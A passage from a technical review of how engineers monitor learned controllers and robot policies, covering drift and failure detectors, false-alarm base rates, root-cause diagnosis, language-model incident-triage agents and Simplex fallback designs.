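Khilji and colleagues reject the conclusion that learned policies are robust, because most of the comparisons were flawed. With measurements delayed by ten seconds, the learned autoscaler's cost was 965 units lower than that of a simple threshold rule. The rule had no stabilizing mechanism, so the delay made it swing between the minimum and maximum number of copies. The researchers then replaced it with a controller built to the specification of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software. This controller ignores small deviations and waits five minutes before removing copies. Against it, the learned autoscaler's advantage with delayed measurements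 shrank about 42-fold, to 23 units. The production-like controller had lower costs in the other three conditions, including the undisturbed one, and also with delayed measurements when its utilization target was 60% or more.

DeepRM's advantage had a different cause. The comparator did nothing in 68.6% of steps because of how the experiment delayed decisions. Delaying them differently cut DeepRM's advantage by 63%.

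Decima held up better, beating both the supplied scheduler and a stronger one. But at a quarter of the planned delay, the supplied scheduler won 24 of 30 runs. Decima's released code can't reproduce the comparison behind its published 21% improvement, and the margin Khilji and colleagues could reproduce was 3%.

The study therefore does not establish whether drift harms learned orchestration more than conventional control. It also ran no drift monitors, so it provides no direct evidence on early warning. The malicious changes altered DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states but reduced its lead over the comparator only from 24.5 to 23.6. A monitor that compared DeepRM's actions with its usual ones could have correctly raised a drift alarm even though no failure followed.

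### Signals that precede a robot's failure

A monitor may miss drift that does matter. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested several detectors on shifts of four sizes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector found 30% of the smallest shifts, after 7.4 days on average, and 90% of the largest, after 2 days. A detector based on maximum mean discrepancy found no shifts of any size, although the same measure worked well when Agia used it to compare robots' successive plans. How well a test works evidently depends a lot on its settings and what it measures.

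Many robotics researchers therefore monitor the policy as well as its inputs. Mahato and Ren recorded the activity in one layer of OpenVLA at each step and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from earlier steps. In failed episodes with the black rectangle, the regression identified the last 15 steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A simpler method, which measured how much the arm's actions varied when the image changed slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance.

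The classifier's high score may come partly from recognizing familiar episodes, because the researchers fitted and tested it on episodes with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.689. The failure times came from automatic rules, such as too little progress in 25 steps, and nobody checked them by hand.

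Agia's monitor, Sentinel, needs no examples of failure. One part of it, called STAC, samples many possible plans each time the policy replans and measures how much their distribution has changed over the steps that successive plans share. It adds up the changes during the episode:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\left(\bar\pi_{i},\ \tilde\pi_{i+1}\right)$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ is the distribution of the overlapping actions in plan $i$, $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ is the distribution of the same actions in the next plan, $\hat D$ is a statistical distance, and $j$ is the number of times the policy has replanned by time $t$. STAC raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the sums from successful episodes.

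On the box-closing task, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. It is much worse at detecting a policy that consistently follows a bad plan, and it detected only 44% of failures in tests where most failures were of this kind. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, to check whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and the vision-language model detected 93% of those failures. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

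Other detectors use different signals:

- *SAFE* (2025) learns from the policy's internal activity in both successful and failed episodes.
- FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines unfamiliar observations with uncertainty about the next actions. It averages over a window of time because policies can often handle brief, mild drift.
- ActProbe, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, uses only the policy's planned actions: how large they are and how much they change between plans.
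- Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, forecast the consequences of a proposed action so that an alarm can come before the robot carries it out.

Huang and colleagues also tested detection from the first quarter of each episode, and ActProbe's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.83. Part of that score may reflect episode length, because ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input and a quarter of a long failed episode covers more steps than a quarter of a short successful one.

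### What a clock can achieve

A successful episode usually ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed one often continues until a time limit. Suppose 90% of successful episodes end by step 30 and all failed ones run to step 38. A timer that raises an alarm at step 31, without measuring anything about the robot, would detect every failed episode and raise no alarm in 90% of the successful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, would be 95%.

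Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, prove that the best balanced accuracy any clock can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \max_\tau\left[F_S(\tau) - F_F(\tau)\right]\right)$$

where $F_S(\tau)$ is the share of successful episodes that have ended by step $\tau$ and $F_F(\tau)$ is the share of failed ones. In the example, this gives (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. The researchers applied the formula to 25 published sets of robot episodes, and the result was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

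Li and colleagues then calibrated an actual clock the same way as FIPER. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.971 and FIPER's was 0.712. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of five tasks. They also used a score that gives more credit for earlier alarms, and on that score the clock was never significantly better than FIPER. But FIPER scored only 0.554 on the block-pushing task by this measure, and a monitor that never raises an alarm would score 0.5.

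The clock also did well on the chair-pushing episodes from Agia's real robot, with a balanced accuracy of 0.90. STAC's variants reached 0.75 to 0.85. The vision-language model reached 0.95, but with only 20 episodes, its lead over the clock could be due to chance. STAC's running total can only grow during an episode, so elapsed time directly affects its score.

An experiment with another robot policy, GR00T, confirmed the cause. Over 816 new episodes, the clock scored 0.500 when every episode ran for a fixed time and 0.965 when successful episodes stopped early.

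One remedy is to compare only episodes that are still running at a given moment, so that elapsed time can't distinguish them. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data. STAC scored 0.49 to 0.63 on simulated block-pushing. These results are mostly better than chance, but far below the headline figures.

Li and colleagues also measured how much camera images improved a monitor that already used the robot's position and actions. In 1,248 episodes, the images raised AUROC by 0.0035, less than the 0.02 the researchers had set as the smallest gain of practical value. They conclude that useful warning of the onset of failure has not been established. A time limit can still be a sensible safeguard, since a robot that takes far too long has probably failed, but it doesn't require a learned monitor.

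### Ranking scores and usable lead time

Lead time is the time between a correct alarm and the failure it warns of. AUROC measures only how well a monitor's scores separate failing steps or episodes from healthy ones, not lead time. Researchers calculate AUROC after they know which episodes failed and when, but an operator has to choose a threshold in advance and respond to every score that crosses it.

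Mahato and Ren's appendix shows how far the two measures can diverge. They set each threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with normal images, and made the robot pause during alarms. The table gives the results with the black rectangle, for their logistic classifier and for a simpler monitor that uses the average difference between failed and successful episodes:

| Monitor | Layer | AUROC | Average lead time (steps) |
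|---|---|---|---|
| logistic classifier | 16 | 0.815 | 182 |
| logistic classifier | 8 | 0.811 | 164 |
| average difference | 16 | 0.612 | 375 |
| average difference | 8 | 0.604 | 405 |
| average difference | 10 | 0.572 | 430 |
| logistic classifier | 10 | 0.557 | 335 |

The monitors with the lowest AUROC had the longest lead times, which would be expected if their early alarms were mostly false. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every episode would have the longest possible lead time but be useless. Even the best classifier's lead time of 182 steps is doubtful, because the researchers had fitted it to recognize the last 20 steps before a failure. It also raised about 10 separate alarms per episode, so the first may have been unrelated to the eventual failure.

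Measuring lead time requires knowing when the failure began. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) watched 500 episodes for each of three robot policies and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. They argue that SAFE often raises alarms too early or too late because its training treats every step of a failed episode as a failure, including the normal steps at the start. They trained their own detector on a small number of hand-marked episodes. On unfamiliar tasks, its best version had a per-step AUROC of 0.905 for one policy and 0.858 for another, compared with 0.766 and 0.819 for the corresponding version of SAFE. For the third policy, OpenVLA, it reached only 0.630, slightly below SAFE.

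At its most accurate threshold, the detector's average alarm time was earlier than the average onset of failure, but individual alarms could still have come after failure began. Even an alarm that comes before the onset may not leave enough time to prevent the failure.

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured how late a robot can make an emergency stop and still prevent a failure. Their robot carries an object on a flat plate at high speed, and the object can slide off. For each failure, they replayed the motion and triggered an emergency stop at different moments to find the last one at which stopping still saved the object. A later alarm may correctly predict the fall, but too late for an emergency stop to prevent it.

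They also tested versions of the detector from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), which learns only from successful episodes. These versions detected every failure, but only 37% to 39% of their alarms in simulation were correct. Their overall accuracy equaled the share of correct alarms, so they must have raised an alarm in every episode. The paper that introduced the detector had reported a milder form of this problem, in which thresholds set under familiar conditions made it too cautious on real robots that started in unfamiliar ones.

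How early an alarm must come depends on what the response can do. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (*RESCUE*, 2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot at regular points and restarted it many times from each one. In one set of 66 failed episodes, only 14 had a saved point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery move, in which the arm pauses, releases what it holds if necessary and backs away, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, an alarm at any saved point would probably not have led to success with either response, though the robot could still have started again.

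Agia states that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and is not designed to predict them. Its vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for detecting a stalled robot but too slow for stopping a collision. The same delay would hardly matter in a cooled room, where temperatures may take many minutes to reach a limit.

### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a monitor checks a system once an hour, and a failure follows in 1% of those hours. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the hours before a failure and in 5% of the healthy hours. The probability that an alarm is correct is

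$$\Pr(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

Out of 10,000 hours, 100 precede a failure and 90 of them set off the alarm. The other 9,900 hours produce 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. The person on call would get about 1.4 alarms a day.

People often overlook how an event's rarity affects such figures, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still raised false alarms in around 1% of cases. At that rate, nearly half of the alarms in the example would be correct.

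Robot experiments can make a monitor look more useful than it would be in service, because the robots fail so often. OpenVLA failed in 46% of the episodes that Ma and colleagues studied. With the same 90% detection and 5% false alarms, the share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common failure is:

| Share of periods or episodes that end in failure | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
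| 46% | 94% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Some robot monitors also allow a higher false-alarm rate. ActProbe's default threshold allows an alarm in up to 15% of successful episodes. Mahato and Ren's best classifier raised 3.32 alarms per episode with normal images, although it was active in only 2.6% of steps. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since the robot often failed with normal images too. The researchers set the threshold on the same episodes, so new episodes could produce more alarms. Repeated drift tests on many variables would add false alarms.

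Whether a low share of correct alarms is acceptable depends on the cost of responding. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting a robot is still worthwhile. In simplified form, it is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{F}$$

where $p$ is the share of episodes that fail, $d$ is the share of failures that the monitor detects, $S$ is the average saving from stopping a failed episode early, and $F$ is the average extra cost of a false alarm. In their experiments, even a perfect detector that recognized every failure immediately could afford false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes. A real monitor that they tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate made the robot's work more expensive than never intervening. Standard measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but by cost none of them beat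 never intervening in any of 15.

These limits are strict because stopping a doomed episode saved only the time left before the episode's time limit. Failures in other systems can do more damage. In the example with hourly checks, the formula gives a 5% limit on false alarms if preventing a failure saves 5.5 times as much as a false alarm wastes. A false alarm that returns a cooling plant to its old rules for an hour wastes only a little energy, while overheated servers could cost far more than 5.5 times as much. An operator could therefore reasonably let software switch controllers on an alarm that is right 15% of the time, but might not want the same alarm to wake an engineer.

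## How do engineers find the cause after an alarm?

An alarm usually shows that something has changed but not why, and the right response depends on the cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose monitor reports a sudden drop in page visits by younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case engineers need to retrain the model. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the model's inputs, in which case they need to repair the software that delivers those inputs. The drift alarm is the same in all three cases, so engineers need other records to tell them apart, such as the age of the data, error logs and the dates of marketing campaigns.

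### What to record

For a learned controller, these records need to cover every step of the loop:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| raw readings, with the time of each measurement | Did a sensor fail, or did a reading arrive late? |
| inputs exactly as the model received them | Did software between the sensor and the model change or fill in a value? |
| versions of the model, its configuration and the surrounding software | Did the behaviour change with a release? |
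| the action the model proposed | Did the model choose badly? |
| the action the equipment applied | Did another program or a person override the model? |
| each monitor's score and alarm state | Which signal changed first? |

The system needs to save the model's inputs as well as the raw readings, because engineers can't always reconstruct the inputs later. The software that prepares them may have changed since then, or a reading that is now in the database may have arrived too late for the model to use. The machines' clocks also need to be synchronized for the timestamps to be reliable. If two clocks differ by a minute, an effect can appear to come before its cause.

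Engineers can record everything a slow controller does. The cooling controller of Zhan and colleagues has about 80 readings and 22 settings. Storing two copies of each takes about 200 numbers per step. At eight bytes per number and one step every five minutes, that is less than half a megabyte a day. Google's virtual-machine scheduler handles up to 100 requests a second in one cluster, or 8.6 million a day. For a system this fast, an operator might keep full records only for a random sample of decisions and for the minutes around each alarm.

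### What replay can and cannot show

Replay means running a model on logged inputs. The same version of the model should reproduce the logged action. If it doesn't, something missing from the record affected the decision, such as a random number or a different software library. Engineers can also run the previous version on the same inputs to see whether a new release changed the decision.

Replay is misleading when engineers use it to judge a different policy over many steps, because the logged readings depend on the actions of the policy that was running. Suppose a controller held a room at 24°C for an hour with its fans at 60%, and engineers replay the readings through a policy that prefers 50%. Every logged reading is 24°C, so the new policy appears to keep the room on target while using less energy. In the real room, the slower fans would have let the temperature rise, and the new policy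 would have received a warmer reading at the next step.

Video streaming has the same problem. A streaming program chooses the picture quality of each segment from the network speed it has measured, but its choices can affect that measurement, since a small segment may finish downloading before the connection reaches full speed. *CausalSim* (Alomar, 2022) corrects for this effect by learning how the system responds to actions and inferring the hidden conditions behind each log. It needs data from a trial that assigned several algorithms at random. In tests that included more than ten months of data from a real streaming service, its errors were on average 53% lower than those of an expert-designed simulator and 61% lower than those of one built with ordinary supervised learning. It also led to different conclusions about which streaming algorithms work well, and a real deployment supported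 those conclusions.

A cooling operator could collect similar data by randomly choosing which controller runs each day. But a building provides only one comparison a day, while a streaming service can collect thousands.

### From alarm to cause: a worked case

In a simplified cooled room, the heat that the air carries away is

$$Q = k f\,(T - T_s)$$

where $f$ is the fan speed, $T$ is the room temperature, $T_s$ is the temperature of the supply air, and $k$ depends on how much air the fans move at a given speed. In normal operation $k$ is 10, the supply air is at 16°C, the room is at 24°C and the servers produce 48 units of heat, so the fans run at 60%. One morning, the fans speed up to 80% and an alarm goes off. Any of four causes could produce exactly this speed:

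- The controller's thermometer reads 2°C too high, so the controller cools the room to 22°C. The room is then only 6°C warmer than the supply air instead of 8°C, and removing the same heat takes a third more air.
- The servers' workload has grown, and they produce 64 units of heat.
- A new model has started to keep the room at 22°C for no good reason.
- A clogged filter has cut the airflow at every fan speed by a quarter.

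Each cause leaves a different pattern in the record:

| Signal | Normal | Thermometer reads high | Larger workload | Bad model release | Clogged filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| controller's thermometer | 24°C | 24°C | 24°C | 22°C | 24°C |
| second thermometer | 24°C | 22°C | 24°C | 22°C | 24°C |
| heat from servers, from their power draw | 48 | 48 | 64 | 48 | 48 |
| measured airflow, as a share of the maximum | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
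| fan speed the previous model picks from the same inputs | 60% | about 80% | about 80% | well below 80% | about 80% |

Suppose the alarm goes off at 09:20, twenty minutes after engineers released a new model. To check whether the release is the cause, the engineer on call runs the previous model on the logged inputs. It also picks a fan speed of about 80%, and the log shows that the fans began to speed up at 07:40, before the release. The servers' power draw is normal, which rules out a larger workload. Airflow is 80%, as expected at that fan speed, so the filter is clear. The second thermometer reads 22°C while the controller's reads 24°C, and the maintenance log shows that a technician replaced the controller's thermometer at 07:30.

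To confirm the diagnosis, the engineer switches the controller to the second thermometer, and the fans return to 60%. Restoring the previous model would not have helped, because it would have received the same false readings.

Without the second thermometer and the airflow meter, the faulty thermometer and the clogged filter would produce identical records. With the airflow meter but not the second thermometer, the readings would imply that the air was removing 10 × 0.8 × 8 = 64 units of heat, although the servers produce only 48. The engineer would know that at least one measurement was wrong, but not which one.

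### Causal maps

The table assumes a single cause, but when several things change at once, engineers need to work out how much each contributed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose doing this with a map whose arrows run from causes to effects. The map includes the data at each stage, the real-world quantities behind the data, and "modulators" such as the model version or the age of the data, which affect how a stage turns its inputs into outputs. After an alarm, engineers use the map to find the subsystem responsible, then the component within it. If they trace the shift to the incoming data and no internal fault explains it, they check whether the outside world has changed.

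A variable on the map can drift because its causes have drifted or because it now responds to them differently. Engineers can divide responsibility by replacing the old version of each part with the new one, in every possible order, and averaging each part's effect. These averages are called Shapley values. Suppose that in the cooled room, the servers' heat rises from 48 to 56 units in the same week that a filter loses an eighth of its airflow. Together, these changes raise the fan speed from 60% to 80%. The extra heat alone would raise it to 70%, and the reduced airflow alone would raise it to 68.6%. The heat adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 11.4 if it comes second, for an average of 10.7. The filter's average is 9.3, and the two averages add up to the 20-point increase.

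Leest and colleagues have not yet tested the maps in experiments. The approach also needs detailed records of where data came from, but existing tools often trace only whole tables or columns, and tracing individual observations remains an open problem. Attribution methods of this kind usually need a map without cycles, so engineers would have to draw each time step of a closed feedback loop separately.

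### Classifying the kind of drift

Software can also run several drift monitors at once and infer the cause from which one raises an alarm first. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, using a simulated aircraft that follows a runway's centreline with a camera. One monitor checked the camera images, and an alarm from it meant a degraded camera. Another checked the output, the aircraft's estimated position and heading relative to the centreline, and an alarm from it meant a new environment, such as an unfamiliar airport.

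Each monitor trains a neural network to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network can't do better than chance. The monitor bets on the guesses as described earlier for test martingales, and after $S_n$ correct guesses out of $n$ its wealth is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

A correct guess multiplies a monitor's wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, which takes at least 13 guesses. In 100 trials, the correct monitor detected a noisy camera after an average of 14.9 samples and a new airport after 21.7. An older martingale method took 38.1 and 62.8 samples, respectively.

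Hindy and colleagues also measured how much a correct diagnosis matters. The right repair for a noisy camera was to replace it, and the right repair for a new airport was to retrain the model with extra weight on recent images. Before the drift, the model's mean squared error was 0.17. Afterwards it was:

| Drift | No repair | Ordinary retraining | Repair meant for the other cause | Correct repair |
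|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy camera | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| new airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

At a new airport, replacing the camera did almost nothing to reduce the error. When the images were noisy, retraining on them helped somewhat, but left the error more than twice as high as replacing the camera did. An operator who always responds to drift by retraining would therefore have larger errors than necessary whenever a sensor was the cause.

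The method can only recognize kinds of drift that engineers chose in advance, and one kind can set off more than one monitor. In another test, a noisy camera set off the image monitor after an average of 15.5 samples and the output monitor after 26.2, so the diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first. A third monitor, designed to detect changes in brightness, was the first to go off for 89% of those changes.

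The patterns also differ between systems. Hindy and colleagues expect a degraded sensor to change the inputs but not the outputs. In the cooled room, however, the input (the faulty thermometer's reading) stayed at 24°C while the output (the fan speed) rose. Engineers would have to work out the pattern for their own loop, preferably by introducing faults in a simulator.

### Surrogate models and feature attribution

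If the evidence suggests the model caused the problem, engineers need to know why it took a particular action. They can train a surrogate, a simpler model such as a short decision tree, to copy the controller's actions. For the bad release, surrogates of the new and previous models might show that the new one speeds up the fans above 22°C, while the previous one did so above 24°C.

A surrogate that matches 95% of a cooling controller's actions would still differ from it about 14 times a day, and the strange action under investigation may be one of those. A surrogate can also match the controller's actions while relying on different inputs. If temperature and server power always rise together in the log, the surrogate may rely on power while the controller relies on temperature. The two would then act alike until something, such as a broken thermometer, made the two readings diverge.

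Feature attribution scores how much each input affected a model's output. A popular method, LIME, scores the inputs to a single decision. It changes them slightly many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model are the scores. The best-known result for a learned controller comes from *Sinan* (2021), which describes a system that allocates processors to the parts of a cloud application. The system uses a neural network to predict the application's delay under different allocations.

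The researchers ran a test social network whose delay kept spiking even though few people were using it. They took moments when the delay exceeded its target, multiplied each component's recent resource use by 0.5 and 0.7, and applied LIME to the model's predictions. A Redis database that stored the links between users had the highest score, 5,110, followed by a component with 1,610. Within Redis, the most important resource by far was the memory that holds cached data from disk.

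This led the researchers to check how Redis used memory. They found that Redis was configured to save its logs to disk every minute and stopped answering requests while it copied the data. Turning off these saves removed most of the spikes. In a model trained on data from the corrected application, the same database's score fell to 452.

LIME narrowed the search but did not find the misconfiguration, which was not among the model's inputs. The researchers found it by reading the settings and confirmed it by changing them. The fault was in the application rather than in Sinan's model, so the case shows that a good model can help diagnose the system it controls. It is weaker evidence that attribution can find faults in the model itself.

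Attribution scores describe what a model relies on, which may not be a real cause. An attribution method could correctly show that the predictions of the hotel simulator that linked open valves with hot rooms depended on the valve, but an engineer would still have to notice that the simulator had the effect backwards.

### Tracing a failure to training examples

When a model has learned the wrong behaviour, engineers may want to know which training data taught it. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if training gave one example more or less weight, without repeating the training. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply them to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The influence of a demonstration $\xi$ on the robot's performance is

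$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an $H$-step run of the trained robot, and $R$ is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. The term $I$ estimates how much more likely the robot would be to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if training gave more weight to the demonstrated action $a$ in situation $s$. A demonstration therefore gets a low score if it encouraged the actions that the robot took in failed runs. Engineers can remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain the robot.

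In one experiment, a real robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding the bin, and the rest showed picking it up first. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable, and the robot could not see the change. The robot always slid the bin and failed every time. After the researchers used the scores to choose its training data, it picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

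In another experiment, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf and succeeded in only 44% of runs. It often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing the top book to fall. In the training data, horizontal pulls had appeared more often with a white background, and the robot had learned to associate the two. Filtering the data raised its success rate to 84%. A competing method that compared successful and failed runs appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause instead of the background.

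These success rates come from only 25 runs each, but the improvements are too large to be due to chance. Scoring a full dataset takes about as much compute as training the policy, and the scores are noisy when engineers have few runs to analyse. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilised after 25 to 50 runs on two simpler tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder one. The method also ranks demonstrations even when they didn't cause the failure. If a robot's gripper breaks, some demonstrations will still get the lowest scores, so engineers should rule out hardware faults first.

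### Language-model agents

Much of this work is searching logs and testing one explanation after another, which language-model agents can now do. Researchers have tested these agents mostly on ordinary cloud services rather than learned controllers. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran nine agent designs on 500 faults in an application made up of many small services. With Qwen 3.5 Plus as the language model, the agents named the faulty service in 42.6% to 79.6% of cases, depending on the design. The best designs let the agent choose each query based on the previous results. Switching one of these designs to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 90.0%, at about 22 times the cost.

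The agents were worse at explaining how a fault had spread. Lu and colleagues compared the links between services in each agent's explanation with the true ones, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. Even when an agent had named the right service, the average score never exceeded 0.67. The researchers also studied 154 failed runs of one design by hand. Several of the mistakes they found would be serious for a learned controller:

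| Mistake | Share of failed runs, Sonnet | Share of failed runs, Qwen | Possible equivalent in a cooled room |
|---|---|---|---|
| no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% | accepting a fan speed of 80% as normal |
| treating silent, flat or missing data as healthy | 30% | 44% | trusting a temperature that never leaves its target |
| blaming the most dramatic signal | 42% | 33% | blaming the hottest server instead of a blocked vent |
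| not checking that the cause came first | 4% | 9% | blaming the 09:00 release for a change at 07:40 |

A prototype that checks for such mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks. This suggests that part of the problem is poor procedure, which developers can fix without a better model.

A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. In *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026), GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on another. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents on faulty data, therefore scores the evidence and reasoning as well as the answer. Poor scoring can also give wrong answers high marks. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model attributed failed file uploads to a vague backend problem when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. The answer still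 scored well because it shared many words with the correct one.

Agents do worse in conditions closer to production. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live systems, where they could run commands and attempt repairs. Their success rate at diagnosis ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%. Adding brief, harmless disturbances lowered the success rate of every agent by 2 to 11 percentage points, because the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of those with new kinds of failure. When a disk returned occasional read errors, the agents blamed the application's code, and no agent proposed checking the disk in the runs the paper describes. An agent with the same habit might blame a controller's model when the fault is in a thermometer.

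A successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis was right. In the same tests, agents that had misdiagnosed a problem still fixed it 22% to 62% of the time, sometimes by matching a familiar symptom to a standard remedy. The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

Companies already use such agents in production, though they have published little about how often the diagnoses are right. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes a Microsoft agent for cloud databases that follows a graph of troubleshooting steps learned from over 1,300 past incidents. The agent can query the databases' telemetry but can't change it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk on using Claude for incidents at Anthropic, Palcuie (2026) rated Claude superhuman at reading logs and traces but said it still struggled to distinguish causes from correlations.

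*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that investigated a night-time alarm about stalled responses from an AI model. In less than 14 minutes, the agent narrowed the possible causes to a software bug or a lack of capacity and recommended a next step. The engineer on call had to decide which cause to pursue. Across all the agent's work, 96.9% of its tool calls only read data.

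## What should the software do by itself when a monitor fires?

The system often has to be made safe before anyone finds the cause of an alarm. The Amazon agent described above took almost 14 minutes to narrow the cause of one alarm down to two possibilities. In that time, a cooling controller with a five-minute cycle makes about three decisions, while a controller that reassigns a server's processor cores every 25 milliseconds makes more than 33,000. Only software can respond fast enough to limit the harm from the second controller.

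### A learned controller with a trusted fallback

The best-known design for an automatic response is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a fallback, and a rule for switching between them.

Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct. The system runs the fast program under a time limit and checks that its output is in order, which takes much less work than sorting. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is correct however bad the fast program is, as long as that program can rearrange the items but not change them.

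A control command is harder to check than a sorted list because we may not know the correct fan speed, for example. Simplex therefore checks whether the fallback could still recover the system after the command. This prevents disasters but not waste, because a poor command can still pass the check and run.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had then been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

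The fallback doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A robot's fallback might only be able to stop the robot.

### Why the switch has to come early

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback controller applies maximum braking. At speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a_{\max}$, the rover stops in a distance of $v^2/(2a_{\max})$. The fallback can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the nearest obstacle is further away than that.

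A rover moving at 2 metres per second that can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop. If an obstacle is 1.3 metres away and the learned controller, which acts every 0.2 seconds, commands the same speed, the rover will be 0.9 metres from the obstacle at the next decision and unable to stop in time. The software therefore has to brake now, even though the obstacle is still beyond the rover's stopping distance.

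In general, let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $\beta(s)$ be the fallback's action. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

$$s \in R \ \Rightarrow\ f(s,\beta(s)) \in R$$

Once the system is in $R$, the fallback can keep it there forever. The software must switch to the fallback whenever the learned controller proposes an action $a$ for which $f(s,a)$ is outside $R$.

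Engineers can apply this rule by simulating one step ahead or, if the system is unpredictable, by calculating every state it could reach in one step. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also describes a method that takes less computation, which is to shrink $R$ by the furthest the state can move in one step and switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

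The same calculation shows why a person may be too slow even for a cooled room. Suppose the room must stay below 27°C and can warm by up to 1°C between five-minute readings. After the fallback takes over, the room warms by another 1.5°C while the chillers start. The recoverable region therefore ends at 25.5°C, and the software has to switch to the fallback at 24.5°C. If an engineer made the switch instead and took 15 minutes to respond, the room could warm by 3°C more. The alarm would then have to go off at 21.5°C, so it would always be on in a room with a target of 24°C.

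### Simplex on real hardware

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the design for a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. The learned controller is a small neural network, and the fallback multiplies the four measurements of the pendulum's state by fixed numbers. The researchers approximated the fallback's recoverable region by an ellipsoid, the set of states $x$ for which

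$$x^{\mathsf T} P x < 1$$

where the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the boundary. The software switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. Because the index is quadratic, 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distance from balance to the boundary.

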